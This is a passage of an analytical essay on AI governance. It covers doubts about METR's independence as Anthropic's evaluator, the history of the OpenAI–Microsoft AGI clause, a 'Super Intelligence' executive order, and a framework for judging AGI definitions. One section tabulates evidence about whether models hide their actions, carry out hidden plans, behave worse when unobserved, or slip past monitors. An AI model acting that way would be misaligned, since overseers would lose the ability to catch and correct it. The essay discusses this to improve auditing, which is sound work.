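Gyges considers METR's personal ties to AI companies the most serious problem. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works out of a research center that also hosts people from AI labs. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw.

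Gyges also thinks METR, with about 35 employees, is too small to check a company that employs thousands. The November study took about 27 person-weeks, which was enough to answer one question in depth but not to monitor the company.

The third objection is about money. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges considers a valuable gift. METR also received $10 million through a RAND Corporation program funded by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and co-wrote the 2025 pilot report. Gyges suspects that the donors expected the money to reach METR but admits being unable to prove it.

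Finally, METR has no authority. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

The objections about friendship and money give more reason to discount METR's agreement with Anthropic than its criticism. If METR favors the company, "far from adequate" is, if anything, too mild. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring and about the threshold are a better test of its independence than the finding that research has sped up. Those doubts were awkward for the company, whereas Amodei had already named faster AI research as his main concern.

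The objection about authority is correct whatever METR's motives are. Anthropic has since signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to use outside auditors, but it still chose METR and set the terms. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports a further proposal that "auditees can pay but not select", under which Anthropic would help pay for reviews but someone else would choose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report, though Mowshowitz notes that it did not do so in August.

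### Evidence that would confirm or refute the claim

Outsiders can learn almost nothing from the absence of a catastrophe. A year without one has a 99.9 percent chance of happening if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, and a 99 percent chance if the risk is 1 percent. Outsiders need evidence about the smaller claims that the developer's claim depends on.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
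|---|---|---|
| The models can't hide what they are doing | Independent testers, with access to unreleased models, try hard to get them to do so and fail | A model carries out a hidden plan in a realistic test |
| Monitors would catch a harmful attempt | They catch nearly all the attempts that testers plant without warning | They miss many, or were not running on some of the traffic |
| Good behavior in tests carries over to real work | Models behave the same when they can't tell a test from real work | They behave worse when they think nobody is testing them |
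| Research has not doubled in speed | The whole range of estimates is below 2, using a formula fixed in advance | The whole range is above 2 |

Even if monitors caught all of 100 planted attempts, their true miss rate could be as high as 3 percent. The planted attempts would also include only tricks that people had thought of, so independent teams should design them separately and publish how many they tried.

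Outsiders also need proof that safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that lasted eleven months before Anthropic discovered and disclosed it. Testing how well the filters work would not have revealed the gap. An auditor could check whether a filter is running by comparing the company's traffic records with the filter's records at random times.

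Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims are currently too vague to verify. She wants evaluators to publish the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can judge the interpretation themselves and need only trust that the evaluators are not lying. The November redactions show how far Anthropic and METR are from that standard. Where a company has good reason to keep data private, a second team with the same access could write its own conclusions before seeing METR's. If the two teams disagreed, readers would learn how much the conclusions depend on judgment, even without seeing the data.

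Companies can also answer specific questions in writing. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, it completed an "assurance checklist" for METR, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. A written answer doesn't prove anything by itself, but a later leak, lawsuit or investigation could show it was false, which is hard to do with a rating of "low".

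All of this evidence goes out of date. METR's reviews appeared 97 and 113 days after the date that Anthropic's report covered, and Anthropic had released newer models in the meantime. If progress has doubled in speed, as much progress happened in those 113 days as would have taken more than seven months at the earlier rate. To check a claim that capabilities are limited, reviewers would need to rerun the tests on each new model before the company's staff began to rely on it.

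## Who sets the definition and what depends on it

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is hard to apply, but only the company's own safety rules depend on it. For almost seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft made valuable rights depend on whether OpenAI had built AGI. They changed who would decide that, and then took AGI out of the deal.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

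When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. The agreement included a clause meant to protect OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. According to Huxiu, if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to the technology that came afterward.

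OpenAI's only public definition of AGI was the one in its Charter. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, observes that a contract needs something more concrete. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's AGI as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human". Unlike the Charter, this version explicitly excludes physical work and requires only that the system match human performance. Under a contract, either of these small changes could have brought the declaration of AGI forward by years.

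An ambiguous definition is worth money to whoever can interpret it. Suppose Microsoft's rights were worth $10 billion a year, and reasonable people could date AGI anywhere from 2027 to 2030. If OpenAI's board chose 2027 rather than 2030, Microsoft would lose three years of rights, worth $30 billion. According to Fortune, Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies contained a different test. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Neither company had published the agreement, so the report relied on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Accounts differ on whether the profit test replaced the board's decision, as Huxiu describes it as a second trigger added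 to that decision.

The ability to generate $100 billion in profit is a strange test of intelligence. A system that only placed advertisements might pass it, while a brilliant general system might earn very little if competitors sold similar ones at cost. The test makes more sense as a contract term, because it lets investors keep their rights until OpenAI can pay them the return they agreed to. But a system could meet it before earning the profit, so the companies could still have ended up arguing over sales forecasts.

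In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft also reduced how much depended on the panel's decision. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032, even for models built after AGI, though its exclusive rights would still end with AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the "contractual definition of AGI" had not changed.

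Two months later they replaced the trigger with fixed terms. Microsoft (2026) announced that its license would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, subject to a total cap but "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison took that phrase to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone.

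| Terms | Who decides whether AGI exists | Test | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | No public test beyond the Charter | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with an expert panel to verify | A contractual definition | Exclusive rights, and rights to research methods until 2030 at the latest |
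| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing |

Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026, but by then saying so had no effect on OpenAI's rights or Microsoft's. He told them that AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement. Around the same time, Altman told TIME that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, and Mark Chen, its research chief, said the company had come 80 percent of the way. Under the old clause, the board would have had to settle on one answer. This doesn't show why the companies dropped the clause, and Huxiu points out that they could have had many commercial reasons.

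### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

A government can rename a technology on its own. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not law. The White House said the new term better captures the technology's promise and rapidly advancing capabilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

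The order takes its definition of AI from an existing statute. The definition covers machine-based systems that pursue goals set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Spam filters and the machines that read handwritten addresses at the post office both fit this definition.

Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey expects organizations to have trouble managing two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, which only Congress could make law.

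The new word spread quickly but unevenly. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) found that the government site AI.gov used "AI" 45 times on October 2. By October 29 the site was titled "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI". California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

People who warn about superintelligence usually mean something much narrower. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Astra does not meet this description because people still do some cognitive tasks better.

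| Sentence | In the executive order's sense | In the October 2025 statement's sense |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence already exists" | True, and has been for decades | Not true of any released system |
| "The government should promote superintelligence" | It should support AI of some kind | It should help build systems that outperform everyone |
| "Developing superintelligence should be illegal" | Spam filters should be illegal | The position of the people who signed |

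In November, Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". Someone could agree with him and also support the prohibition, because the two positions are about different things. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress from California, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for frontier language models close to or past "the high bar of super intelligence". Congress and federal agencies would then use "SI" to mean different things.

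The definition matters more if people can go to prison for breaking a law that depends on it. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September would ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Stan (2026) reports a maximum sentence of 20 years in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. Terms such as "significantly" and "essentially all" are clear enough for a public appeal, but a prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system met them.

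A ban on development also has to work before the forbidden system exists, so it would need to forbid an earlier step that regulators can observe, such as a training run above a certain size.

### An accord that doesn't need a definition

Technology executives signed a separate, voluntary accord with the White House on the day of the order. The voluntary approach fits the administration's stated preference. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

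The accord has "Super Intelligence" in its name, but its commitments apply to the companies that signed it, so people can judge whether a company has kept its commitments without deciding whether its models are superintelligent. One commitment is to use outside auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire these auditors. According to Reuters, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The companies must therefore choose auditors before they know all the standards their auditors may have to check.

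### A framework for judging definitions

In June 2026, J. E. Aguilera Briones's paper *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposed DAF-AGI, a way to judge definitions of AGI before anyone relies on them. It grades a definition as low, partial or high on each of five criteria and gives reasons for each grade. The table shows the grades for the popular definition, that an AI is an AGI if it beats humans at many cognitive tasks, and for the definition in OpenAI's Charter.

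| What the criterion asks | Beats humans at many tasks | OpenAI's Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Could competent judges agree on whether a system passes? | Partial | Partial |
| Does the definition require a breadth of ability that nobody can adjust after seeing the results? | Low | Partial |
| Does it specify whether the system must set its own goals? | Low | Partial |
| Does it specify whom or what the system must match? | Low | Partial |
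| Will the same rule mean the same thing later? | Unstable | Partial |

Aguilera Briones does not add up the grades, because a total would hide where two definitions differ. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the verdict, and who may revise the definition. The audit gives no grade either, since a definition can be sound even if its author profits from it.

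Such an audit of the Microsoft clause shows that, before October 2025, OpenAI had written the only public definition, stood to gain from a declaration and had the sole power to make one. The panel added outside verification, but OpenAI had still written the Charter and would still benefit from a declaration.

Aguilera Briones then tested a claim that AGI had arrived, on the grounds that current systems outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under the performance-based definition, which has three low grades in the table. It failed under the definitions based on levels of ability, psychological profiles and efficient learning. It could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI could replace workers. It also could not be judged under the remaining position, that AGI is not a yes-or-no matter.

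The result should be treated as a demonstration, because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, graded them and ran the test alone, and says that others still need to apply the framework independently. At least one grade is debatable. Aguilera Briones gives the Charter only a partial grade on autonomy, saying it doesn't state its position, but its definition begins with the words "highly autonomous systems". A partial grade might be right, since "highly" is vague, but another grader could reasonably have chosen "high".

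Independent graders could measure how often this happens. With three equally common grades, two people who graded at random would agree a third of the time. If they actually agreed on 60 percent of grades, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance would be

(0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.4

on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. That would be too low for a framework meant to settle expensive disputes.

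The evidence is also old, from sources published in 2024 and 2025. The verdict based on efficient learning is the most likely to have changed, given Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

Aguilera Briones also limits what the framework is for. Declarations of AGI, and the laws and contracts that depend on them, need an agreed definition first, but research on how AI systems behave and what risks they pose can go ahead without one.

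### Different purposes need different definitions

DAF-AGI is designed for settling whether a system has met a definition, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* accepts that forecasting and triggering safeguards would call for different priorities. One reason is that mistakes have different costs. Let p be the probability that a system has reached some level, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting is worthwhile if

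p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

Suppose that failing to recognize a dangerous AGI system would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. Developers should then add safeguards once the probability that a system is AGI exceeds 1 percent. In a contract, declaring AGI too early might cost one company about as much as declaring it too late would cost the other, which puts the threshold at 50 percent. If the probability is 20 percent, developers should add the safeguards, but the companies should leave the contract unchanged.

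A safety rule and a contract would usually need to measure different things, because a system can be dangerous without meeting the Charter's definition. In principle, they could share a definition and differ only in how much confidence they require that a system meets it.

The three purposes also conflict over who may change the wording.

| Purpose | What the definition has to do | When it should change |
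|---|---|---|
| Scoring forecasts | Give a clear result that forecasters can estimate in advance | Never while a forecast is open |
| Triggering safeguards | Give early warning, even from uncertain evidence | Whenever testers find a new danger or a test stops being useful |
| Settling contracts | Give a yes-or-no verdict that neither side can manipulate | Only when both sides agree |

ARC-AGI-2 shows the conflict between safety testing and forecasting. As the best models' scores approached 90 percent, safety testers who relied on the benchmark would have needed a harder one, while anyone who had forecast when AI would pass 90 percent needed the original to stay unchanged.

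### Who could write an official definition

Standards organizations are an obvious choice to define AGI because they already write technical definitions. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works with companies and others on voluntary AI standards, but it is part of the executive branch. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports that within days of the September order, NIST said on its website that it was updating its communications to use the new term. An agency that has to adopt the president's term for AI would probably struggle to defend a definition of AGI that he disliked. Private standards bodies are more independent of the government, but the companies affected by a standard can come to dominate the committee that writes it.

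Government security agencies and testing institutes can examine models that the public can't see. Under a June 2026 order, the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as "frontier", according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Because the benchmark is secret, developers can't train a model to pass or fail it, though they can ask in advance whether a model they are building is likely to qualify. But outsiders can't check whether the benchmark measures anything relevant, or whether the NSA applies it in the same way to every company.

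Three proposals in Congress would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced AI. Hashim and colleagues explain that the government could then block dangerous models, and that one of the bills would require approval before any advanced model's release. A regulator with that power would need rules for which models it covers and which are dangerous, but neither rule has to mention AGI.

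Expert panels can weigh evidence that no single test captures, but the choice of members may decide the verdict. Suppose four of seven members think matching the median skilled adult is enough for AGI, and the other three insist on the Charter's definition. The panel would classify a system that met only the weaker standard as AGI. If a supporter of the Charter's definition replaced one of the four, the panel would reach the opposite verdict on the same system. A panel therefore needs a definition before anyone appoints its members, or whoever appoints them will in effect choose the definition too.

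### The case against an official definition

Some objections apply whichever body writes the definition. An official definition would give legal force to one view of which abilities matter, though people reasonably disagree about that. Companies would also have a reason to design around it, for example by selling three specialized systems that together do everything a forbidden general one would.

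An official verdict of "not AGI" could also mislead people. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity while people were still arguing about whether it was an AGI. If a government had ruled that it wasn't one, some customers and legislators would probably have taken that to mean it was safe.

Moving the decision from a company to a ministry doesn't necessarily make it fairer. Aguilera Briones warns that a government may serve its own security services or a favored national company, and that a domestic author needs the same audit as a foreign one.

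The main counterargument is that somebody's definition will be used anyway. Huxiu notes that four prominent definitions of AGI all came from people trying to build it, and that Chinese developers, who are catching up quickly, had no part in writing them. Aguilera Briones thinks a country can safely adopt a foreign definition if it can audit the definition, contest changes, certify systems itself and stop using the definition when it no longer serves the public.

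Those protections matter only if a law or contract depends on the term "AGI", and legislators can usually avoid the term by naming the abilities, companies or training runs they want to cover. OpenAI and Microsoft, which had more money at stake in a workable definition of AGI than almost anyone, chose to use calendar dates instead.
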